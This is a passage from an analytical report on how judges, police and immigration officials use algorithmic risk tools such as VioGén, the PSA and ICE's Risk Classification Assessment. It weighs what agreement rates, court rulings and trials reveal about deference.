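The judges also had to decide what Ewert needed to prove. The Federal Court of Appeal had required him to show that the tests produced false results for Indigenous people, or were likely to. His own expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, could not confirm either. Hart thought some cultural bias was more likely than not, but said its effect could be anything from tolerable to profound, and nobody had done the research needed to determine how large it was.

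The Supreme Court of Canada held that Ewert had to show only that the prison service had failed to take reasonable steps, not that the results were inaccurate. In practice, that might mean showing some reason to doubt the tests. The service had known about the concern since 2000. It had studied other tests and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but had done nothing to check these five. The court's approach seems a better way to divide the work than the one in *Loomis*, because the prison service has the records and staff to study a test and a prisoner does not.

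The court declared that the service had broken the law and said that, to keep using the tests, it must at least research whether they worked differently for Indigenous offenders. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, however, because the evidence before the trial judge could not support a finding that the tests overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

Ewert also waited 18 years for the remedy, a declaration that more research was necessary. He filed his first grievances in April 2000, as Matychuk recounts on the Canadian legal blog ABlawg. The duty comes from a law about federal prisons. Its wording would cover a computer's score as well as a psychologist's, but it does not bind police forces or visa offices.

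### Explanations under EU law

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the screening of airline passengers. An EU directive lets national authorities compare booking data with police databases and with criteria set in advance, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An official must review each match individually. The court held that, before any court case, the authorities must make sure a passenger can understand how the criteria and the programs that apply them work, well enough to decide whether to sue. They need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. In court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, how the programs work and the rest of the evidence. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where this would threaten state security.

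The court also held that the directive does not allow self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human review. It reasoned that finding out why such a system produced a match may be impossible, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy. Under the European ruling, this is a reason not to use that kind of tool, whereas the Wisconsin court had let judges use a score that nobody in the courtroom could explain, as long as they read the warnings. Even with the European ruling, a traveller who only gets extra questions at the airport may not know that software selected them.

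In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union examined in more detail what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified only as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the court's decision.

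CK sued, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to say what information the company had to give her. His list included the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, he also wanted the company to list other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With all of this, she could have found almost any mistake in her score and learned a good deal about how the company treated other people.

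The EU court instead entitled people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, according to the central passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so the company cannot satisfy the duty just by handing over a complex formula. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For Maria, a sentence such as "with one move instead of four, your risk would have been medium" would be more useful than pages of code. But it would not help her check whether the company had described its program honestly, which was the purpose of the expert's list of other scores.

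According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that claims a trade secret must take the issue to an authority or court, which balances the two sides' interests. A judge can therefore examine material that the customer cannot see. The Wisconsin judges who decided *Loomis* did not have the tool's weights.

CK's case concerned a private company and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not govern police investigations or criminal prosecutions. The right she used applies to automated decisions. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court had held in its earlier SCHUFA ruling that a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever decides about the contract "draws strongly" on it. But an agency whose official actually weighs the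 case may owe the person less explanation under this rule.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover decisions in which an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final decision. The organisation must give the affected person, on request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police, border and court systems, so the article could matter a great deal for the tools compared here.

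The right has considerable limits, though. It covers only software that meets the Act's definition of AI, which may exclude a questionnaire scored with fixed points or a set of rules written by staff. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can restrict the right, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

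An explanation of the tool's role may also be too general to reveal a mistake. If an official writes only that a high risk score contributed to a refusal, Daniel learns nothing about the missed hearing and Maria learns nothing about her moves. And someone whose application is in a slow queue may not yet have a decision to ask about.

### What reaches visa applicants in Canada

Canada's immigration department has published far more about its visa triage than the UK Home Office has about IPIC. The Canadian system handles visitor visa applications made from abroad. It can approve eligibility in routine cases, but only an officer can refuse an application. An officer also checks the automatically approved applicants for other grounds of exclusion.

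*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the official documents with what applicants write online. One is the department's impact assessment, a standard form with 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it. Only nine of the 65 ask for a long answer. The department rated the system's overall impact as moderate, the second of four levels, and its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". In the form, the department mentions bias testing and records of overrides, but repeatedly notes that the material is not public. It also gives little detail about which facts the system uses or how it defines complexity.

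The other document was a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. It identifies the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of branching questions. The reviewers praised the model as transparent and suggested trying more complex ones, but the department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. An outside expert could learn quite a lot from the two documents about how the department built and checked the system.

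To study the applicants' side, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada in September 2025. A topic-modelling program sorted the posts by subject into 42 groups, and the researchers kept the three about visitor visas. They read and coded the posts in those three groups by hand, roughly 160 posts or about 5% of the total. They coded the official documents separately, looking at administrative procedures, the discretion left to officers, and the algorithm.

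Das and colleagues describe three asymmetries between the documents and the posts. The epistemic asymmetry is that reviewers can examine the decision tree, while applicants try to work out the criteria from each other's refusals. In one post, a man with C$1,500 had been refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover because of his finances, and his friend asked whether that was not enough money. Other users typically advised applicants to prove that they owned property or had leave from work. This advice is a guess about what officers want, and it might lead some people to shape their applications around rules that do not exist.

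The official documents describe one procedure for everyone, but applicants suspect that the department treats them differently depending on their nationality, the visa office or whether they already hold an American visa. The impact assessment refers to a gender-based analysis but does not substantially address nationality or wealth. Applicants may be wrong about how much these factors matter, but they cannot find out from the assessment.

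The third, which the researchers call temporal-relational, is about how waiting affects families and jobs. The assessment treats the consequences as reversible. One woman wrote that the department had refused visas for her parents and brother, and that she needed her parents' help because her baby was due in November. A visa granted the following year would reverse the refusal, but her parents would still have missed the birth.

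This evidence is suggestive, but it cannot show how much of the confusion comes from the triage system. Reddit users are not a representative sample, as the researchers acknowledge. A bigger problem is that the documents concern one tool, while the posts concern the whole visa process and rarely mention algorithms. Officers made the refusals that baffled applicants. The researchers did not compare these applicants with people in a stream without automated triage, or ask whether anyone had read the impact assessment. Still, applicants were asking what had counted against them and how long they would wait, and the published documents would not have answered either question.

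Some applicants' complaints may have more to do with Chinook, a separate tool that the department has used since 2018. It condenses visa files into simplified views so that officers can process them faster. Immigration lawyers say that officers sometimes rely on these summaries instead of reading the full application, and that refusals with standard wording seem unconnected to the evidence. The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Even if that is true, a summary can leave out the document an applicant most wanted the officer to read. The triage system's impact assessment would not help these applicants, because it covers a different tool.

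The officer could not explain the triage either. According to the impact assessment, officers do not know the rules that sort the applications and receive no information about the system's analysis. The department says this is meant to protect their independent judgment, which is a sensible aim. But it also means that an officer who refuses an application cannot tell the applicant how the software classified it, or whether that classification is why the decision took so long.

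## What deference is and how to measure it

Canada's visa officers cannot follow a triage result that the department does not show them. Most of the other officials compared here do see the tool's output. They can reach the same answer as the tool for several reasons, and the records usually look the same whichever reason applies. Critics often cite how rarely these officials depart from the output as proof that the software is making the decision. That may be true in some agencies, but the rate alone does not prove it.

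### Why a decision matches the output

Suppose a tool recommends cash bail and the judge orders it. She has deferred only if she would have released the defendant without payment had she not seen the recommendation. If she had already decided on cash bail after reading the police report, she and the tool merely agree. Deference can improve a decision. For example, a judge who overlooked two missed hearings probably has good reason to change her mind when the tool's report lists them.

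Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants. To detect it, researchers need to either know how good the advice was or give other people the same advice and tell them it came from a human expert. A judge who would follow a probation officer just as readily may be too trusting, but not because the advice came from a computer.

In selective adherence, the judge follows the tool mainly when it confirms what she already believes. She might accept a high score for a young man she distrusts and dismiss the same score for a defendant who reminds her of her son. Her agreement rate could be a moderate 60%, which looks like independent thinking. If she would have made the same decisions without the tool, it has changed only the reasons she can give for them.

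Officials may also follow a tool because a rule tells them to. If a police force forbids officers to lower a risk score, an officer who thinks a score is too high will leave it unchanged, and the officer will appear in the record to have agreed with it. Training that officer to think more critically would not help, because the force made the choice.

| Pattern | What the official does | What researchers need to compare |
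|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Decides as the tool suggests, for whatever reason | Outputs and final decisions |
| Deference | Follows an output but would have decided differently without it | Similar cases decided with and without the tool |
| Automation bias | Gives an output more weight than it deserves | The weight given and the tool's accuracy, or the same advice from a person |
| Selective adherence | Follows an output mainly when it fits an existing belief | Responses to the same output for different people |
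| Obedience | Follows an output because a rule requires it | The agency's rules and the official's own opinion |

Agencies usually have the data for the first row because they record both the output and the decision. They rarely collect the evidence needed for the other rows.

### What a 95% agreement rate can hide

Imagine that officials decide 100 cases with a tool and match its output in 95. If they would have matched it in 90 cases anyway, the tool changed five decisions. But the same 95% could come from very different situations:

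| Matches without the tool | Matches with the tool | Decisions changed | Share of would-be disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 45 | 90% |
| 80 | 95 | 15 | 75% |
| 90 | 95 | 5 | 50% |
| 95 | 95 | 0 | 0% |

Someone who knows only the 95% cannot tell which row applies. The number in the first column tends to be high when most cases are easy, because a competent official and a reasonable tool will both get those right. A low agreement rate can be just as misleading. If officials match a tool in 70 cases but would have matched it in only 40 without seeing it, they have changed 30 decisions.

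The last column matters too. In the third row, the tool changed only one in 20 decisions, but officials followed it in five of the ten cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. A defender of the tool would probably quote the first figure and a critic the second.

These are net changes. An official who dislikes software might reject the tool's advice in two cases where she would have made the recommended decision on her own. To get from 90 matches to 95, she would then have to follow the advice in seven cases where she would otherwise have decided differently, so the tool would have changed nine decisions.

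A single case can't show what the official would have done without the tool. PBS Wisconsin described a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond, and the defence asked for a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return). The official called it "a close call" and chose the signature bond, to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Because the call was close, the official might well have made the same choice without the tool, even though the explanation sounds like deference.

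### How Spanish police use VioGén

Spain introduced VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer interviews the woman who reported the violence, checks other evidence, such as records and witness accounts, and fills in the form. According to a 2024 investigation by The New York Times, the form had 35 questions, each answered yes, no or not applicable. They included whether the man had used a weapon, whether his attacks or threats had escalated in the previous six months, and whether the woman had told him in that time that she wanted to leave.

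The partly secret formula then produces one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Women at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls. At higher levels police patrol near the woman's home and track the man's movements, and at the extreme level they guard her around the clock. *Homicidio de pareja (2007-2016)* (Santos and González, 2017) describes a second form, which officers use as often as necessary to update the risk while a case remains open.

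The officer is supposed to make the final assessment. The Interior Ministry's *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020) describes the risk assessment as help for a professional who has to decide. But officials told The New York Times that police accept the score about 95% of the time.

That figure probably dates from 2014, since Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, attributes it to a study by Zurita Bayona from that year. The developers have revised the questionnaire since then, so the rate may not describe the version that officers were using ten years later. Zurita Bayona also had ties to one of VioGén's creators. González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas list Jorge Zurita Bayona as a collaborator in their book on the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*,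 and López Ossorio helped create VioGén. The officials who spoke to the newspaper may have had newer data, but the article does not mention any.

Even if the rate is still correct, it has no baseline, because nobody has published how often officers would choose the same level if they assessed the woman without seeing a score. VioGén could therefore be anywhere in the table above.

Accounts also differ on what officers may change. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* says officers can increase the score, while The New York Times describes a general power to overrule it. If officers can only raise the score, the 95% includes every case in which an officer thought the risk was lower but had no way to record that, and those cases would be obedience. The 5% would also be more informative, since every change would show that an officer judged the risk to be higher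 than the formula's score.

An agreement rate could also overstate deference because the officer answers the tool's questions. An officer who thinks a woman is in serious danger could mark a doubtful item as present, and VioGén might then produce the risk level the officer already had in mind. The database would show agreement, although the officer had in effect overridden the tool. How often this happens is unknown.

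When the answers contain errors, an officer who accepts a score may be accepting the result of a bad interview. More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire. A woman named Luz told The New York Times that police repeatedly rated her as low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. An officer without software would have heard the same incomplete story. After Luz worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme.

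### Women killed after a low score

The New York Times reported that partners or former partners had killed 247 women since 2007 after police assessed them with VioGén. The ministry refused to disclose those women's scores. The newspaper instead used reports that a Spanish judicial agency released almost every year from 2010 to 2022, which gave the scores of 98 women who were later killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as negligible or low risk.

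VioGén's error rate cannot be calculated from this sample because it includes only women who were killed. The calculation would also require the number of women who received the same scores and survived. In 2024, about 83% of women with active cases were rated as facing little risk. If the scores had been unrelated to the danger, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have had such a rating. The actual number was 55, so women with higher scores seem to have faced more danger. As a rough estimate, their risk of being killed was nearly four times that of women rated as facing little risk.

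That estimate mixes cases from different years, and police protection may have saved some women with high scores, which would make VioGén look less accurate than it is. The ministry also objected that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. The 98 women are not a random sample of the 247.

Killings are also so rare that almost any prediction about them will look poor. The 247 deaths amount to about one for every 3,300 of the 814,000 women who reported violence. The ministry's figures on repeat violence are more useful because they cover everyone at a given risk level. About 8% of women at negligible risk and 14% at low risk reported further harm. A woman told that her risk is low might be surprised to learn that it is one in seven, particularly if the police then do little more than phone her.

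None of these figures measures deference. A wrong score can be blamed on deference only if the officer would have rated the woman's risk higher without it. Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022, after her husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her as low risk, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. Her neighbours said that the police never interviewed them, and the police recorded that she was tired and wanted to go home. An officer working without VioGén might have had just as little information and also rated her as low risk.

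Later events are better evidence that the score itself mattered. Hemid's brother-in-law said he asked her assigned lawyer for help when her husband ignored a restraining order, and that the lawyer told him the police would do nothing because of the low score, though this is one relative's account. In 2016, a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing both her negligible score and her husband's clean criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Because the judge gave two reasons, it is hard to know whether the score changed the decision.

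The ministry says VioGén has reduced violence, and by its figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Other things changed over the same period, including how police and courts treat such cases, and there was no comparison group. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied the system, told the newspaper that its effectiveness remains unclear.

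### The 2025 overhaul

In January 2025 the Spanish government replaced the system's rules with a new protocol for assessing risk and following up cases, set out in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). According to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the new version, VioGén 2, can no longer label a woman as facing no risk. Officers must enter more information, agencies can share it more easily, and some women will receive a personal protection plan. Officials said they had planned the update long before the criticism.

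Removing the lowest label, "negligible", seems sensible because it was probably the most dangerous one to accept without thinking. But the change may not make officers more independent. Officers who used to accept "negligible" and now accept "low" are following the tool as much as before. Old and new agreement rates will also be hard to compare, because the set of labels officers accept or change is different. When the government announced the overhaul, VioGén had more than 100,000 active cases, about 85% of them rated as posing little risk. Better outcomes for that group would be a good sign, but would not show whether the formula or the officers had improved.

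### The Dane County trial

Researchers in Dane County could measure what judges do without a tool because they withheld the PSA in half of the cases in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the supporting data only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group.

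The official at these hearings is a court commissioner, although most of the research uses the term "judge". Commissioners may ignore the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*. In every case they also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or criminal history.

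Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests and simplified the decision to a choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Staff calculated a recommendation even when they withheld it from the judge, so the researchers could count how often the judge's decision matched a recommendation the judge had not seen. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

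| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Matched a recommended signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
| Matched recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Signature bonds ordered | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in about three out of four cases when the judge saw them (right-hand column), but would have matched in about 70% of all cases without the judge seeing them. Seeing the tool therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about 54 of the 948 decisions. With a standard error of 2.0 points, the true effect could plausibly lie between about 1.7 and 9.5 points. The judge switched to the PSA's recommendation in a little under a fifth of the cases where the two would have disagreed.

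In the trial's table, judges' decisions matched the PSA 70% of the time in cases where they did not see it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead report 70% as the rate at which judges in the group that saw the PSA followed it.

Comparing overall bail rates can hide the PSA's influence. In the bottom row, the judge ordered 705 signature bonds in each group because two opposite shifts cancelled out. The judge became more likely to order cash bail when the PSA recommended it, by about eight points, and less likely when it did not, by about three and a half.

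### Whether following the PSA reduced errors

Deference would be welcome if it led to better decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a signature bond as an error if the defendant then missed court or committed a new crime. They also counted cash bail as an error if the defendant would have done neither on a signature bond, though nobody can observe this second kind of error directly.

The random assignment offers a way around this. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would attend court on a signature bond. Each of those people receives either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is unnecessary. So if the share of correct signature bonds falls by one point, the share of unnecessary cash bail must rise by one point:

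change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in correct signature bonds)

In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 51.6% of defendants received a signature bond and attended court when the judge had no PSA, compared with 51.1% when the judge had one. Unnecessary cash bail therefore rose by about 0.6 points. The share who received a signature bond and then missed court rose from 23.1% to 23.3%. The combined error rate was about 0.8 points higher with the PSA, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation and found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

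They also estimated that applying every PSA recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. Whether that is worse overall depends on how much weight an unnecessary bail order gets relative to a missed court date or a violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge's decisions were clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. For violent crime, they were preferable even if an unnecessary bail order counts only 0.35 times as much as a violent offence. So in this county, more deference would probably have harmed defendants without making the public noticeably safer.

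*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report, covers the whole trial with a two-year follow-up and finds somewhat clearer effects on decisions. For example, among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest, commissioners gave 58% a signature bond without the PSA but only 45% with it. Most of the others received cash bail of $500 or less. An average effect of a few percentage points can therefore include a much larger effect on people with high scores.

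These shifts made no detectable difference to what defendants did afterwards. In the group with the PSA, 28% committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low ones. Bail itself also seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even a perfect tool could have improved little.

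The trial covers only one county and one tool, and the same officials decided cases with and without the PSA. They may have learned from the printouts what the PSA treats as risky and applied that knowledge when they had no printout, in which case the comparison would understate the tool's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that this did not happen and cite earlier evidence consistent with that assumption. Despite these limits, the trial is much stronger evidence about deference than any agreement rate alone.

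### Judges who depart from the advice

In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing risk tool to identify people whom judges could divert from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how judges used it in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Their study was observational, so it is less secure than a randomised trial, but it covers a longer period. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often overrode the tool and that its influence fell over time. Many critics would instead expect officials to become more dependent on a tool as they get used to it.

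Frequent overrides did not make the sentences fairer. Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race all helped predict when judges departed from the advice. Most of these were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants tended to receive longer ones. That looks more like selective adherence than deference, although judges may have known things about the cases that the data did not include. Their simulation suggested that always following the tool would have led to shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, with slightly more reoffending. Virginia wanted the tool to keep low-risk people out of prison, so by that standard the judges deferred too little.

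In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined which overrides help. They studied bail decisions by 62 judges in a place that assigns cases at random, so they could compare judges who handle similar defendants. Some judges made better decisions than the algorithm would have. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those judges were less likely to release people whose case files described aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

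With only 62 judges, this is suggestive at best, but it shows why a high override rate is a poor target. An agency could reach one by encouraging officials to act on hunches about out-of-state addresses. It would do better to find out what information officials use when they depart from a tool, and whether that information predicts anything.

Wider evidence on how tools affect courts is fairly weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk tools than without. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts that adopt a tool often change other things at the same time, so a drop in incarceration may have little to do with judges following scores.

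### Experiments on following advice

In a laboratory, researchers can ask people for a prediction, show them a tool's advice and see whether they change their minds. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did this in 2019, participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases. This is close to a direct measurement of deference, because each person's first answer is the baseline. The method may still miss some influence, since people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it.

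Green and Chen (2019) compared people who saw an algorithm's risk assessments with a control group who did not. Those who saw the assessments predicted more accurately than the control group but less accurately than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better by following it more. The assessments also reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants. Among high-risk defendants, however, they affected the two groups differently, which average accuracy alone would not have shown.

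Most participants in experiments like these are members of the public whose only stake is a small payment. They read a short description in which every fact is relevant, whereas a judge has a thick file, two lawyers and a defendant in the room. The results are useful for showing that advice can change minds, but not for estimating how often it does so in court.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested automation bias more directly, in survey experiments about decisions in public administration. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent one from human experts, along with evidence that contradicted it. Participants were not detectably more likely to follow the algorithm than the experts, though they may still have been influenced by it.

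Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find signs of selective adherence in a sample of the Dutch public, who were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. When they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, the pattern disappeared. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, in which a discriminatory algorithm played a part. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They also warn that it is too early to rule out automation bias, which might grow as officials get used to working with such tools. A survey completed in one sitting cannot measure that change.

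### Why judges may differ from police officers

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest judges rely too heavily on risk tools. That is a fair reading of the research on courts, most of which comes from the United States, but it would be a mistake to apply it to police forces, where there has been no comparable trial. The 95% for VioGén and the 75.5% for Dane County do not show that Spanish police defer more than American judges, because only one figure has a baseline. The number of options also differed, since VioGén had five levels and the trial reduced the judge's decision to two.

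There are still good reasons to expect a difference. At a bail hearing, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer can each give the judge a reason to depart from the recommendation. Nobody does this when a woman reports her husband to the police, and The New York Times found that in some parts of Spain she is not allowed to bring someone she trusts to the interview.

Decision-makers also differ in how much they know beyond what the tool uses. A judge in Dane County could read the police officer's account and hear about the defendant's job and family, none of which the PSA uses. A Spanish officer enters answers from an investigation they carried out themselves, so much of what they know has already gone into the score. The officer may notice fear or hesitation that a yes-or-no question does not capture, but has less independent evidence to challenge the score.

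Officers are also short of time. A commander in Seville said about 20 new cases arrive in his province every day, and a police union said one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims in some places. Checking a score properly could mean interviewing neighbours or calling a school. Bail hearings can be rushed too, but the judge does not have to collect the evidence.

Finally, many judges decided bail for years without a score, but VioGén has been in use since 2007, and many officers will never have assessed a victim of partner violence without it. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who works on the system, said that investigations once relied on the officer's experience and that VioGén now organises and guides them. It is hard to say what an independent assessment by an officer trained with VioGén would look like.

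The ministry could find out how much these officers defer without taking protection away from anyone. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, told The New York Times that people should state their own decision before they see the software's. Police could record the risk level they would choose, then look at VioGén's score, and give the woman the protection for the higher of the two. This would take police time, and filling in the form would already have influenced the officer's opinion. But the ministry would learn how often officers disagree with VioGén before they see its score, which the 95% figure does not measure.

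## How agencies make agreement the easier course

An agency decides how much work it takes for an official to overrule a tool, who checks the decision, and what happens to the official if it turns out badly. These arrangements can produce a high agreement rate even among officials who think carefully about every case.

The best-documented example is the Risk Classification Assessment, which the US immigration agency ICE uses to recommend whether to detain people while the government tries to deport them. ICE has rewritten the tool many times, partly to bring its recommendations closer to what staff were already deciding. When ICE changed the tool again in 2017, this time staff decisions changed too.

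### Two people who can disagree

In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed how the tool works from documents they obtained through years of information requests and a lawsuit. An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or a serious illness, and the tool checks whether the law requires detention. It then adds up points for danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and for flight risk, the chance that the person will disappear before the case is over. It converts each total into a low, medium or high rating.

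A set of rules turns the ratings into a recommendation. The four original recommendations were to release, detain but allow bond, detain without bond, or leave the choice to a supervisor. The officer marks whether they agree and must give reasons if they don't. A supervisor then reads the recommendation and the officer's comments and makes the final decision.

Officer dissent differs from supervisor override. An officer dissents by recording a disagreement with the tool's recommendation, but the supervisor may still accept the recommendation. A supervisor can also override one that the officer accepted.

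Suppose the tool recommends detention for 100 people and the officer would release 20 of them. She has time to write up only the 12 clearest cases, and her supervisor lets 7 of those releases stand.

| Stage | Departures from the tool | Apparent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's own opinion | 20 | 80% |
| Officer's recorded answer | 12 | 88% |
| Supervisor's final decision | 7 | 93% |

The officer disagreed with the software in a fifth of the cases, but the agency's procedure removed most of those disagreements from the record. A researcher with only the final decisions would see 93% agreement and might conclude that the officer trusts the software too much.

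### Five pressures on the officer

The first pressure comes from the default, the outcome that follows if nobody intervenes. A supervisor still has to decide whether to follow ICE's recommendation, but both officials start with something to confirm. The default is stronger after the decision. People whom ICE could legally release can have an immigration judge review their detention only if they ask, and many detainees have no lawyer and never ask. Evans and Koulish conclude that the first recommendation often settles the matter.

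Next, the officer has to justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. Accepting takes a click, while rejecting means finding the relevant facts and writing an argument. Agencies have good reasons to ask for this, since overrides can be biased, as they may have been in Virginia's courts, and written reasons give a reviewer something to check. But an unjustified acceptance can do as much harm as an unjustified rejection, and an agency that asks for reasons only for rejections will have none to check when an officer accepts.

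Review by a supervisor makes the officer's effort less likely to succeed. If she expects her supervisor to reverse half of her release decisions, she has to write two explanations for every person who is released. She may reasonably stop writing them for borderline cases. The supervisor would then see fewer disagreements with the tool and might conclude that it is working well.

A heavy workload makes every extra step harder to fit in. DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the inspector general of ICE's parent department, called the tool time-consuming and ineffective at determining whom to release. Vice, which summarised the report in 2018, said an assessment can involve up to 178 questions and two reviews, and can add several hours to intake.

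Evidence from ICE is mixed on whether busy officers disagree less with the tool's ratings. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, expected dissent to fall in busy offices because reading files and writing objections takes time. They tested a related question, whether an office's caseload affected the gap between dissent from low-risk ratings and dissent from high-risk ones. After accounting for other factors, they found that heavier caseloads went with a narrower gap in an early version of the tool and a wider gap in a later version.

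The last pressure is fear of blame for releasing the wrong person. If an officer releases a man who then attacks someone, her name is on the file and may end up in the news. If she detains a man who would have gone home and attended every hearing, nobody can prove that he would have done so. This fear pushes her towards detention, which makes agreeing with the tool easier when it recommends detention and harder when it recommends release.

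ICE's record fits this pattern closely. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares that record with two sets of decisions by criminal judges.

| Decision-makers | Overrode the lenient recommendation | Overrode the harsh recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| ICE officers before June 2017 | Well over half the time | Almost never |
| Judges in one study of criminal bail | 12% | Over half the time |
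| Judges using Virginia's sentencing tool | 57% | 27% |

Judges can also face public anger over a release, yet those in the bail study mostly departed from the tool in favour of release, so fear of blame cannot be the whole explanation for what ICE officers did. Hausman suggests that the officers' lack of independence may matter, since they answer to supervisors and judges do not. People who choose to work in immigration enforcement may also favour detention more than judges do.

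### A tool edited to suit its staff

The Obama administration introduced the tool after a 2009 review of immigration detention. It hoped to base detention on risk and to nudge officers away from detaining low-risk people. ICE began testing the tool in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013.

Many officers disagreed with both the tool and the administration's wider immigration policy, and some sued over the policy in 2012. Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Many of these versions differed very little, and some were part of the pilot. Evans and Koulish group them into three main periods, with major changes in January 2014 and February 2015.

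In the year after the November 2012 election, disagreement with the tool fell from 30% to just over 15%, although the version in use stayed the same. Koulish and Calvo think staff may have been getting used to the tool. Another possible explanation is the national rollout. Many offices joined between November 2012 and January 2013, and they may have disagreed with the tool less often than the pilot offices did.

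It is also unclear who dissented. Koulish and Calvo usually write about dissent by officers, but they say in a footnote that the word mainly refers to overrides by supervisors. The drop from 30% to 15% could mean that officers objected less, that supervisors did, or both.

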